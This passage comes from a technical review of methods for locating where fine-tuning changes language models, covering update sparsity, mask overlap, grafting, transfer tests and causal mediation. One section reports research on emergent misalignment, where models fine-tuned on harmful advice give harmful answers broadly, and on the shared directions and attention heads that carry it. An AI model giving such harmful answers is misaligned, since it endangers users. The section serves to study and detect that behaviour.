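The best-known evidence for stability comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), and counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%.

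Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed parameters, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank, unlike those of LoRA.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model already writes, so RL itself doesn't seem to cause the sparsity. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its parameters unchanged. DPO, which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's usual output.

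For some models, the number of parameters counted as unchanged depends heavily on the tolerance. In one model, 96.0% of the parameters are unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but only 71.8% are at 10⁻⁸.

Mukherjee and colleagues then returned to the starting model and trained only the parameters that had changed, using the same data and settings. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards the steps of a solution. The average test score was slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9 versus 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 versus 69.8 for PRIME. The two versions matched to within 10⁻⁵ on 94.0% of parameters for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and to within 10⁻⁴ on all parameters for both methods.

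These figures are less impressive than they sound, because parameters outside the mask match automatically. In a PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed in detail, the mask held about 20% of the parameters. If the retrained mask was about that size, the 9.5% of parameters that failed to match are nearly half of it. The perfect match at 10⁻⁴ also needs a baseline, because many of the untrained model's parameters would match at that tolerance too.

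The scores don't single out the mask either. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained 20 random subsets of a small Qwen model, each with 1% of the parameters, and they matched or exceeded full RL fine-tuning. (Each subset needed its own learning rate.)

Mukherjee and colleagues compared three pairs of runs to test whether a *different* run would change the same parameters, which retraining on the same data doesn't test. The last column below applies the formula for excess to their figures.

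| What differed | Share of parameters changed | One-sided overlap | Chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% | 38% |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 48% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 47% |

When only the seed changed, the two runs' regions overlapped by 60.5%, well above the 36.7% expected by chance. But that is only (60.5 − 36.7) / (100 − 36.7), or about 38%, of the way from chance to identical regions. The second run did not change roughly four in ten of the parameters that the first run changed.

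The figures of 26.7% and 33.2% are low mostly because the regions differ in size. In the second row, one region is two and a half times as large as the other, so at most 40% of the larger region could overlap with the smaller. After adjusting for size, the excess is the same in both directions.

The table doesn't establish that changing the data matters less than changing the seed, because each row is a single pair of runs and the last row uses a different starting model. Another way of correcting for size, the correlation between the two masks, gives 0.38, 0.26 and 0.33, which is highest for the pair with different seeds. On either measure, much of the overlap survives a change of data.

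Treating these masks as the location of a skill is also a problem, because each mask contains every parameter that changed by more than the tolerance, which is essentially the whole update. Grafting and reversion can't test such a region, because S and N are always 1. The overlap shows which parameters RL tends to change, but not which of those changes the skill depends on.

### The missing control

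The overlap between seeds could exceed chance for two reasons. The skill may belong in the shared parameters, so every run that learns it has to change them. Or those parameters of the base model may change easily, so *any* training changes them.

To tell them apart, we need runs that teach different skills. We would train one copy of the base model on arithmetic and another on a skill such as French grammar, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and compare masks of the same size. The overlap between those masks should replace chance as the baseline. If it is also about 60%, the overlap between seeds is not evidence of a region specific to arithmetic. If it is close to 37%, most of the excess over chance comes from the skill.

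Mukherjee and colleagues did not run this control. The closest comparison in their table is the change of data, where one dataset is a mixture of preference data and the other contains solutions to mathematics problems. The overlap stayed well above chance. They suggest that the shared parameters reflect a structure in the pretrained model that partly carries over between training settings, which is closer to the second explanation.

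The way computers store parameters is one reason to take that explanation seriously. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that models like these use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. A stored value changes only if training moves it by at least about 0.2% to 0.4% of its size. Suppose training nudges every parameter by 0.00002. A parameter of 0.001 would change, but one of 0.1 would round back to its old value. Two runs teaching unrelated skills would then produce identical masks, made up of the parameters that were small in the base model.

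Real updates are less uniform than this, but Zhu and colleagues found that RL masks contain more small parameters than chance would predict. When they raised the learning rate, more changes were large enough to store, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticize the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which counts a parameter as unchanged even if it doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

Zhu and colleagues also provide something close to the missing control. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, two on code and two on a broad mixture. In one layer, the average J between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. If the masks were the same size, the one-sided overlap would exceed chance by 30% to 37%, only slightly less than the 38% between Mukherjee and colleagues' two seeds.

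This favors the base-model explanation but doesn't settle it. The average combines pairs with similar training data and pairs with different training data, mathematics and code are related skills, and there is no pair of seeds from the same base model for comparison.

A comparison of directions instead of individual parameters gives the skill a larger role. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) takes the 16 main directions of each matrix's update and measures how far those of two runs coincide, from near 0 for random directions to 1 for identical ones. In the small model SmolLM2-360M, the results were:

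| Pair of runs | Overlap of directions |
|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Different data | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Random directions | 0.02 |

Runs on different data overlap about six times as much as random directions do, so the base model accounts for part of the overlap. But runs on the same data overlap far more, and this extra overlap depends on what the model learned.

The measure ignores signs, however. In a Qwen model, a DPO run overlapped almost as much with a run on swapped preferences (0.27) as with a run using a second seed (0.28). The measure can therefore fail to distinguish training a model toward an answer from training it away from that answer.

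### The same parameters or the same function?

Two runs that change the same parameters may still move them in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of RL models trained on mathematics from the same starting model. Within each pair, the two models' updates were nearly orthogonal in each layer, so the direction of one update would barely help predict the direction of the other. One of these models was also among Zhu and colleagues' five, whose masks overlapped more than expected by chance.

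Wu and colleagues infer that separate runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. They may be right, but nearly orthogonal updates can still share an important part. If each update is a shared change plus unrelated noise three times as large, the cosine similarity between the updates is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, even though the shared change might account for the whole skill.

Conversely, two runs can make the same functional change through different parameters. Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in a layer of Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations canceled out and the layer's computation was unchanged. After RL, the overlap between this run's updates and those of an ordinary run fell to chance in that layer but stayed high in the layers they hadn't rotated. They interpret this as causal evidence that the base model influences where the updates occur.

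It also shows that a low overlap between masks doesn't prove that two runs learned a skill differently. With plain gradient descent, the rotated and original layers would learn exactly the same change in what they compute, but in different coordinates. This isn't exactly true of AdamW, which Zhu and colleagues used.

A more direct test is to apply one run's mask to the other run's update:

1. Train runs A and B on the same skill and find a region for each, γ_A and γ_B.
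2. Graft B's values at A's locations, which gives θ_pre + γ_A⊙Δ_B, and compute S.
3. Revert the same locations in run B, which gives θ_pre + (1−γ_A)⊙Δ_B, and compute N.
4. Repeat both steps with B's own mask, with a mask from a run that taught a different skill, and with random masks that keep as much of B's total movement.

If A's mask works nearly as well as B's own, and much better than the other two, the skill depends on the same parameters in both runs. This test borrows only A's mask; moving A's values as well would test transfer. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly used a mask from one checkpoint to graft parameters from other checkpoints in the same run.

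The test would be less informative for masks as large as Mukherjee and colleagues' than for small fitted regions, which could fail it more easily. Applying one seed's mask to the other seed's update would keep 61% of the changed parameters. Yu and colleagues found that a model can still work after a random 90% of its update is dropped, if the rest is rescaled, so almost any mask that kept 61% might pass.

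### How much of the variation comes from the search?

There is little evidence on whether fitted regions are stable. Panigrahi and colleagues state that the regions from different training sets for the same task have "large overlap", but they give no figure. They make this remark in an argument about generalization, which relies on the assumption that the search can return only a limited number of different regions. They trained on five random training sets per task, enough for ten pairwise comparisons per task, but always used the same fine-tuning seed.

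Any figure for the overlap between repeated runs would also need to be compared with the overlap between *different* tasks. In a model trained on eight datasets, the regions for different tasks overlapped very little when each search began with an empty mask. The overlap grew when every search began with the same set of parameters, those that had changed most during fine-tuning, and grew further when that set was larger. The search can therefore create overlap unrelated to the skill.

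The region found also depends on when the search is run. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) tracked a mask of the most important parameters through supervised fine-tuning. By the end, the mask's overlap (J) with the initial one had fallen below 50%, and the upper layers had changed most.

Research on circuits keeps the model fixed, so it better shows how much variation the search alone can cause. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated the search on different samples of prompts and measured how many connections the resulting circuits shared.

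| What differed | Average J |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

It may seem odd that resampling did the most damage. One possible reason is that they resampled with replacement, which repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, so each search had fewer distinct examples. Changing the search settings could do far more damage. For two of the three tasks in the instruction-tuned Llama, some settings gave circuits with a J below 0.1 with the median circuit. (These circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, so a few differences go a long way.)

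Some of this variation comes from approximations that reduce the computation the search needs. But when Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect in GPT-2 small, the effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. More prompts would make the average more reliable, but they would not help if several circuits explain the behavior equally well, as with *p* and *q*.

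Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation between samples by scoring connections more carefully, but they also found a kind of variation that better scoring can't remove. When they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups.

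The J of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts does not necessarily contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task and averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit. An average over several templates can be stable even if the model never uses that combination of connections for any single template. For a fine-tuned skill, fitting a separate region for each prompt format is therefore worthwhile before comparing training runs.

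Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average J is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings. A fixed threshold is less useful for comparing training runs, because the search limits how high the overlap can be. If two searches on the *same* fine-tuned model agree with a J of only 0.56, then a J of 0.50 between two training runs is close to the highest we could expect. But if the two searches agree almost perfectly, a J of 0.50 between runs means that they led to different regions. Fitting the mask twice to one model, on separate sets of examples, is enough to distinguish these cases without further fine-tuning.

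## Transfer: does the located piece carry the skill elsewhere?

A graft puts the region into the exact base model that fine-tuning started from, and the test questions usually resemble the ones that helped to find the region. Transfer changes one of these conditions by moving the piece somewhere new:

- *Another prompt.* We record an activation while the model works on one prompt and insert it while the same model works on another. This tests whether the activation carries the task or only something tied to the first prompt.
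- *Another training run.* We move the region's values into a model that learned the same skill in a separate run. This tests whether the values depend on the other changes made in their own run.
- *A differently fine-tuned model.* We move the region's values into a model that learned something else. This tests whether the piece still works when unrelated training has changed its surroundings.

A region can pass the grafting and removal tests and still fail to transfer. Suppose a model can add exactly when *w* × *p* exceeds ½, and that *w* = 1 and *p* = 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning on addition raises *p* to 1 and changes nothing else, so *p* has S = 1 and N = 1. Fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on date conversion changes *w* to −1. If we set *p* to 1 in the second copy, *w* × *p* is −1 and the model can't add.

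A recipient that already has the skill needs a different score. If we put run A's values into the model from run B and it can still add, the reason may be that this model never relied on the region. We should therefore compare the result with the reversion of run B:

T = (P_swap − P_reverted) / (P_B − P_reverted)

T is 1 if A's values help the model as much as its own values did, and 0 if they help no more than the base values do. If reverting the region barely harms the model, the denominator is close to zero and the test is uninformative.

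If the recipient was fine-tuned differently, we must also choose whether to add the region's update, θ_rec + γ⊙Δ, or overwrite the recipient's values, (1−γ)⊙θ_rec + γ⊙θ_ft. The two operations are the same when the recipient is the base model. In any other recipient, overwriting also erases the changes that the recipient's own training made inside the region.

### Moving an activation to another prompt

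Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke studied abilities of the finished models, not gains from a known fine-tuning run, so the experiment is more useful here as an example of how to test transfer than as evidence about a particular update.

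It had four steps:

1. *Necessity.* Zero a head's output at every token and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Rank the heads by selectivity and keep the top five.
2. *Decodability.* Train a probe to tell from the heads' outputs which task the prompt belongs to.
3. *Same-prompt repair.* Zero the heads again, then restore their original outputs only at the tokens of the prompt, or only at the tokens of the answer, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
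4. *Cross-prompt transfer.* Record the output on a source prompt that asks for one operation, such as addition, and insert it on a target prompt that asks for the opposite one. If the output carries the operation, the model should switch to the source's operation.

The first step produced a selective set of heads in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations. The probes identified the task with 76% to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well. Decodability therefore did little to distinguish the chosen heads from others in the same layers.

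Inserting an activation from another prompt can change the output for many reasons, so the fourth step needed controls. In the same-computation control, both prompts required the same operation, so there was no different operation to transfer. In the same-answer control, the prompts required different operations but had the same answer. Quirke also inserted random changes of matching size, and reinserted prompts' own activations to check that the procedure itself did no harm. A successful transfer had to beat the controls and change which answer the model ranked first.

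Clock arithmetic in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens.

Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 in the same-computation control, so the increase does not by itself show a transfer of addition. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more likely.

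Quirke concludes that the head carried over broad context from the source prompt. This is plausible because the head is in the model's first layer and reads the token vectors before any other layer has processed them. Replacing its output throughout the prompt could bring in much of the source's wording.

Other heads with good repair scores failed too, mostly by having almost no effect:

| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer, in nats |
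|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digit properties | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison, first head | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison, second head | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

The closest result to a successful transfer came from a set of directions in another Qwen head that responded to order, such as largest and smallest. Amplifying the set's effect in a later layer raised the source's answer by 0.222 nats. However, this did not change the model's answer, even on questions where the two options were close, and same-answer controls could produce a similar shift.

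### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a real one, so Quirke tested the method on states that should transfer. One was a function vector, a direction in the activations that earlier work had shown can carry a task between prompts. Adding it to Qwen's activations raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make, but success stayed at zero when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison.

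The second positive control did involve overriding an instruction. Quirke trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact form that could override the prompt. In that model, the intervention raised the switching rate from 4% to 94%, while the best random control reached 33%. The other two models lacked such a state, so they could not show whether the method would detect one.

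The head experiments all tested whether an activation could override an explicit instruction in a large model, and neither positive control covers that case, so Quirke does not rule out that the heads carry an operation. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task received the full transfer test, with 25 hand-built questions per task. The experiments also did not test whether feed-forward networks or larger groups of components carry the operation instead.

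Quirke also tried a direction that separates addition from subtraction inside expressions such as (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. A classifier could easily identify the operation, but adding the direction to Qwen's activations produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 10.9%, which rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer. One way, though, adding the direction hardly changed the output, so that null result is weaker evidence.

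### Swapping in a piece from another training run

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied soft prompts, which are blocks of learned vectors that a model receives alongside its input. Each block had 20 vectors and taught a frozen model one operation on a string of digits, such as shifting left, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. The location of these skills is unusually certain because training changed only the block and left the model's weights alone. The whole gain therefore appears when the block is added and disappears when it is left out.

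The blocks worked well alone, but a model given two at once rarely performed both operations in order. Average accuracy was at most 7.6% across the digit tasks and a similar set of record-editing tasks, compared with 88.2% to 100% when the model applied them in two separate calls. (The second method also has more computation and a written intermediate answer.)

The researchers then retrained each digit skill next to frozen blocks for other operations, so that it could learn to work with them. They tested whether the skill also worked when a frozen block was replaced with one for the same operation from another training run. Every retrained skill and every replacement block scored at least 90% alone.

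| Partner block | Median accuracy on both operations, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Same, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Same operation, another run | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| An operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The replacement blocks started from the same initial values as the old ones, and the runs differed only in which training examples they sampled. That was enough to produce blocks that did the same job alone but could not be swapped for one another in combination. The researchers added the replacement test after seeing earlier results. It covers two models, with three runs of each skill and two runs of each replacement.

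One possible explanation is that a skill works only with blocks it was trained alongside. When the researchers placed a newly learned block for reversing digits after each of six skills, the skill's effect appeared in under 20% of outputs in 16 of 18 cases. With a reversal command the model had learned in pretraining, the effect appeared in at least 96.9% of outputs in every case. The skills had been trained alongside the pretrained command but not the new block, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training together from other differences between the two. Training together is also not always necessary, since the new block combined well with the model's pretrained addition command without having been trained alongside it.

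Tests on the model's activations did not identify a single place where combining the skills failed. In 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models, inserting activations from a run where the first skill still worked raised accuracy by at least 10 points. But in 12 of those 19, the source run had computed an answer that determined the desired one, such as the same digits with every value inverted. The best place to insert activations also varied from case to case.

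In the necessity tests, the researchers replaced the activation coordinates that best revealed the first skill's result with their averages. This did not change the skill's accuracy when it was used alone in any of 32 cases. Pushing activations along directions associated with success did not restore any failed combination either. Inserting an activation can therefore repair a failure even if the model does not normally depend on the coordinates that reveal the activation's content.

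### Moving channels into a differently fine-tuned model

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* tried to restore abilities that a model lost in specialized training. The mathematics-tuned Qwen2.5 from its channel comparison is much worse than the general-purpose model at science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. For each of nine such languages, the researchers selected the 1% of channels whose activations differed most on science texts. They then moved the mathematics model's weights for those channels 40% of the way toward the general model's values, which changed 4.73% of the parameters.

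The average science score rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, while the mathematics score fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. The general model scored 25.5% on science, so the transfer closed about 28% of the gap. Three standard methods of merging the models produced science scores of only 13.0% to 13.4%. A larger transfer followed by brief fine-tuning raised the science score to 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for the same fine-tuning alone.

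It is less clear that the selected channels carried scientific ability. The questions came from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice exam, so guessing should score about 25%. The general model did no better than that, and the mathematics model did far worse, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The transfer may have restored the mathematics model's ability to answer in the right language and format.

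The overlap between the channel sets also suggests that the channels depend more on language than on subject. The sets for mathematics and science in Arabic overlapped by 80.9%, while those for science in Arabic and in English overlapped by only 26.5%.

The procedure also isn't a pure graft because, as with the layers copied from reasoning models, the recipient isn't the model that the source's training started from. Moving the selected channels toward the general model adds part of that model's training and undoes part of the mathematics training, and either change could have improved the science score. Reverting those channels toward the two models' shared pretrained ancestor, without adding anything from the general model, could separate the two effects.

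The researchers also combined three versions of LLaMA-2-13B fine-tuned for mathematics, science and code. Moving selected channels gave an average score of 41.8%. Adding the whole updates gave 41.6%, as did Yu and colleagues' method of deleting random parts of each update and rescaling the rest. The choice of channels therefore made little difference here. All the recipients shared a pretrained ancestor with their sources, so these results don't show whether channels can move between unrelated models.

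### Directions shared by misaligned models

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If models trained on different harmful data all rely on the same internal direction, a direction found in one should also work in the others.

The best-known evidence of transfer comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They computed a misalignment direction from average differences in activations. Directions from different fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. Deleting one model's direction at every layer cut that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting the same direction from models trained with other data and settings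 removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. However, all the models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

The result does not extend to all kinds of harmful training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo and Qwen:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
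| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, as conversation and as code | 0.46 |

The last row, which compares the same advice in two formats, shows that the direction depends partly on how the training data presents its content. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, deleting its own direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but deleting the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. This was a single pair of models, and Li and colleagues report no random direction for comparison, but it shows that if deleting a direction reduces misalignment in one model, it can't be assumed to do so in another.

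The same question can be asked about individual attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 heads by how far inserting a head's output into the base model moved the base model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance.

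Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

Haseeb and Tahir then moved the outputs of the three shared heads between models while both processed the same text. They measured how strongly the recipient preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one, and calculated the same kind of ratio as T above, with activations in place of parameters:

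| Source | Into medical | Into financial | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

By this measure, heads from another model had 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. These percentages are relative to the effect of these three heads, not of fine-tuning as a whole, so a value near 100% does not mean that the heads carry all of the misalignment. The test used nine prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest value runs from 42% to 81%. It measured preferences between prepared answers, all written by the medical model, not the answers a model would write itself.

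Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on harmless medical advice, but they do not report moving its heads into the misaligned models. Doing so would be a useful control, like Quirke's same-computation control. If those heads produced similar ratios, the outputs might carry something common to any fine-tuning on advice. The three harmful datasets also share an advice format, so a model trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

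Nadaf's experiments suggest why a direction might transfer. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same responses under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Nadaf then extracted a small subspace from the difference in activations. Adding that subspace to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of matching size had no such effect. The activation shifts in three separately fine-tuned models also had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

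If fine-tuning mostly uses a direction the base model already has, models fine-tuned from the same base can share that direction even if fine-tuning changed their parameters differently. Successful transfer would then be evidence about the base model's structure, but would not show where each fine-tuning run stored whatever activates that direction.

### Does a failed transfer refute localization?

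A failed transfer may refute only the claim that the skill is portable. Saying that a skill is located in R is a claim about a particular fine-tuned model, and R may depend on the rest of that model. In the toy example, addition is located entirely in *p*, even though *p* does nothing useful in the model where *w* is −1. The soft prompts are a real example, because their location is certain, yet a block from another run fails next to a skill that had adapted to a different version. Separate runs can also represent the same computation in different internal coordinates, as Zhu and colleagues' rotation experiment illustrates, so values from one run may not work in another.

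Transfer can also refute a claim about what the located piece *does*. If a head selects addition, removing it should cause damage, and its output should also affect the choice of operation on more than one prompt. If the output affects a same-computation control just as much, the evidence that the head selects addition disappears, even though the head still matters to the task. Transfer can likewise refute a claim that a region is a reusable module, since reusability is part of the claim.

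So a failed transfer does not overturn high values of S and N, but it limits what we can say about the region and what a developer can do with it. The soft-prompt results also suggest that retraining is not an easy fix. In one set of skills on Qwen2.5-0.5B, retraining the second block on examples of combined operations raised average accuracy to 90.4% on the combinations used for retraining, but accuracy was only 10.4% with first blocks that were not used in the retraining.

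When a region fails in a differently fine-tuned model with the same base, we can check whether the surroundings are responsible by introducing them gradually. Let Δ_rec be the recipient's own update, and build

θ_pre + γ⊙Δ + *t*(1−γ)⊙Δ_rec

for values of *t* from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0 this is the ordinary graft, and at *t* = 1 it is the recipient with the region overwritten. If the skill is already missing at *t* = 0, the region was never sufficient and the localization claim is in trouble. If the skill is present at first and disappears as *t* rises, the recipient's other changes are interfering with it. In the toy example, *w* falls from 1 to −1 along this path, and the model loses addition when *w* reaches ½, a quarter of the way along.

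## Causal mediation: does the region act through the activations named?

Fine-tuned weights affect a model's output only by changing its activations, and many localization claims cover both the region and the activations it acts through. For example, someone might claim that fine-tuning changed the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 5, that these layers now mark the relevant part of the prompt, and that attention heads in layer 20 read the mark. Grafting and reversion test only the claim about the weights. S and N could both be close to 1 even if the heads in layer 20 have nothing to do with the skill, and a monitor on those heads would then fail to detect it.

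Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Here the cause is installing the region's fine-tuned weights, and the mediator is the activations at a named site, such as the outputs of three attention heads at the last token.

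### Direct and indirect effects

Let *w* be 1 if the region has its fine-tuned values and 0 if it has its base values, and let M(*w*) be the resulting activations at the site on a given prompt. Y(*w*, M(*w*′)) is the model's score when the region has setting *w* but we overwrite the site with the activations it would have had under *w*′. Parameters outside the region stay fixed. If they have their base values, Y(0, M(0)) is the base model's score and Y(1, M(1)) is the graft's.

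The three main quantities are:

- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The effects are called "natural" because the site takes the values it would have had under one of the two settings, instead of a value the researcher picks.

| Region's weights | Site's activations | Notation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
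| Base | Base | Y(0, M(0)) | 50 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | Y(0, M(1)) | 82 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | Y(1, M(0)) | 58 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Y(1, M(1)) | 90 |

In this example, the total effect is 40 points. The activations alone produce 32 of them, so the site mediates 80% of the region's effect. The weights add the remaining 8 points by other routes. The 80% is a share of the region's effect, not of the skill gain, so if the region's S were 0.5, the route through the site would account for 40% of the gain.

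The two parts needn't add up to the total. If the activations alone had raised the score only to 60, the indirect effect would be 10 points, or 25% of the total. But holding the site at its base activations would still lower the graft's score by 32 points (90 − 58), or 80% of the total. The difference is an interaction, as with N and S. Most of the effect of the site's activations appears only when the region also changes something else. If the interaction is negative, the site and the other routes can substitute for each other.

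Authors use the names differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the 10 points the "pure" indirect effect and the 32 points the natural indirect effect. Authors should therefore state which activations they moved into which model.

In a medical study, nobody can observe a patient who takes the drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it, so researchers estimate the effects under assumptions. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) lists an especially important one, that nothing the treatment affects may influence both the mediator and the outcome. Neural networks routinely violate this assumption because the region changes activations that feed both the site and the paths around it. But we don't need it in a network, because we can run the model in the mixed state and score it.

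### Patching activations between two models

Activation patching usually copies an activation from one prompt to another within the same model, as in the transfer tests. To measure mediation, we keep the prompt and change the model:

1. Run the graft on a prompt and store the activations at the site, which gives M(1).
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, overwrite the site with the stored activations, and let the later layers compute as usual. The score is Y(0, M(1)).
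3. Do the reverse, storing the base model's activations and inserting them into the graft. The score is Y(1, M(0)).
4. Repeat over many prompts, and compare the results with those for other sites of the same size.

If the answer is several tokens long, the two models may write different words, after which their activations no longer correspond. One remedy is to run both models on the same fixed answer and compare the probabilities they give it.

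To support a claim about the region, the activations in step 1 have to come from the grafted model. Most of the studies below take them from the fully fine-tuned model instead, so they test the effect of the whole update. They can show where an effect of fine-tuning passes through the network, but they don't link it to a particular set of changed weights.

### Two results that come for free

A site can mediate 100% of the effect trivially, in which case we learn nothing about the skill. Suppose the region lies in the first 10 layers of a 32-layer model, and we copy the graft's residual stream after layer 10 into the base model at every token. The later layers are the same in both models, so the base model's output will be identical to the graft's. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove the equivalent result for patches between two prompts. The outputs will also be identical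 if we copy only the last token's stream just before the output layer, provided that fine-tuning didn't change the output layer.

A site can also mediate 0% simply because it comes before the region. The region can't affect it, so M(1) equals M(0) and patching changes nothing. The skill may still depend heavily on that site. For example, an addition skill in layer 10 needs the layers below to recognize digits, which they already do in the base model.

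An informative site therefore lies between the region and the output, but the region can also affect the output through routes that bypass the site. If those routes oppose the effect through the site, the site's share of the total effect can exceed 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found in one model that copying the stream at only two words of a film review moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review.

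The first trivial result also affects how to read layer-by-layer scans. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies one layer's activations at a time between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, then measures how much more probable the patched model makes a preferred response than a rejected one. If the patch covers every token, copying layer 8's activations from the tuned model is the same as running the tuned model through layer 8 and the base model after that, which grafts all eight layers. A large effect at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that layer 8 contributed to it. We would have to compare it with the effect at layer 7.

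### Entity tracking

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching. The paper studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what a text says about the things in it. Each prompt described seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q..."), and the model had to name the object in one of them. Guessing among the seven objects would score 14%.

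They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking considerably, though the training data contained no examples of tracking objects in boxes.

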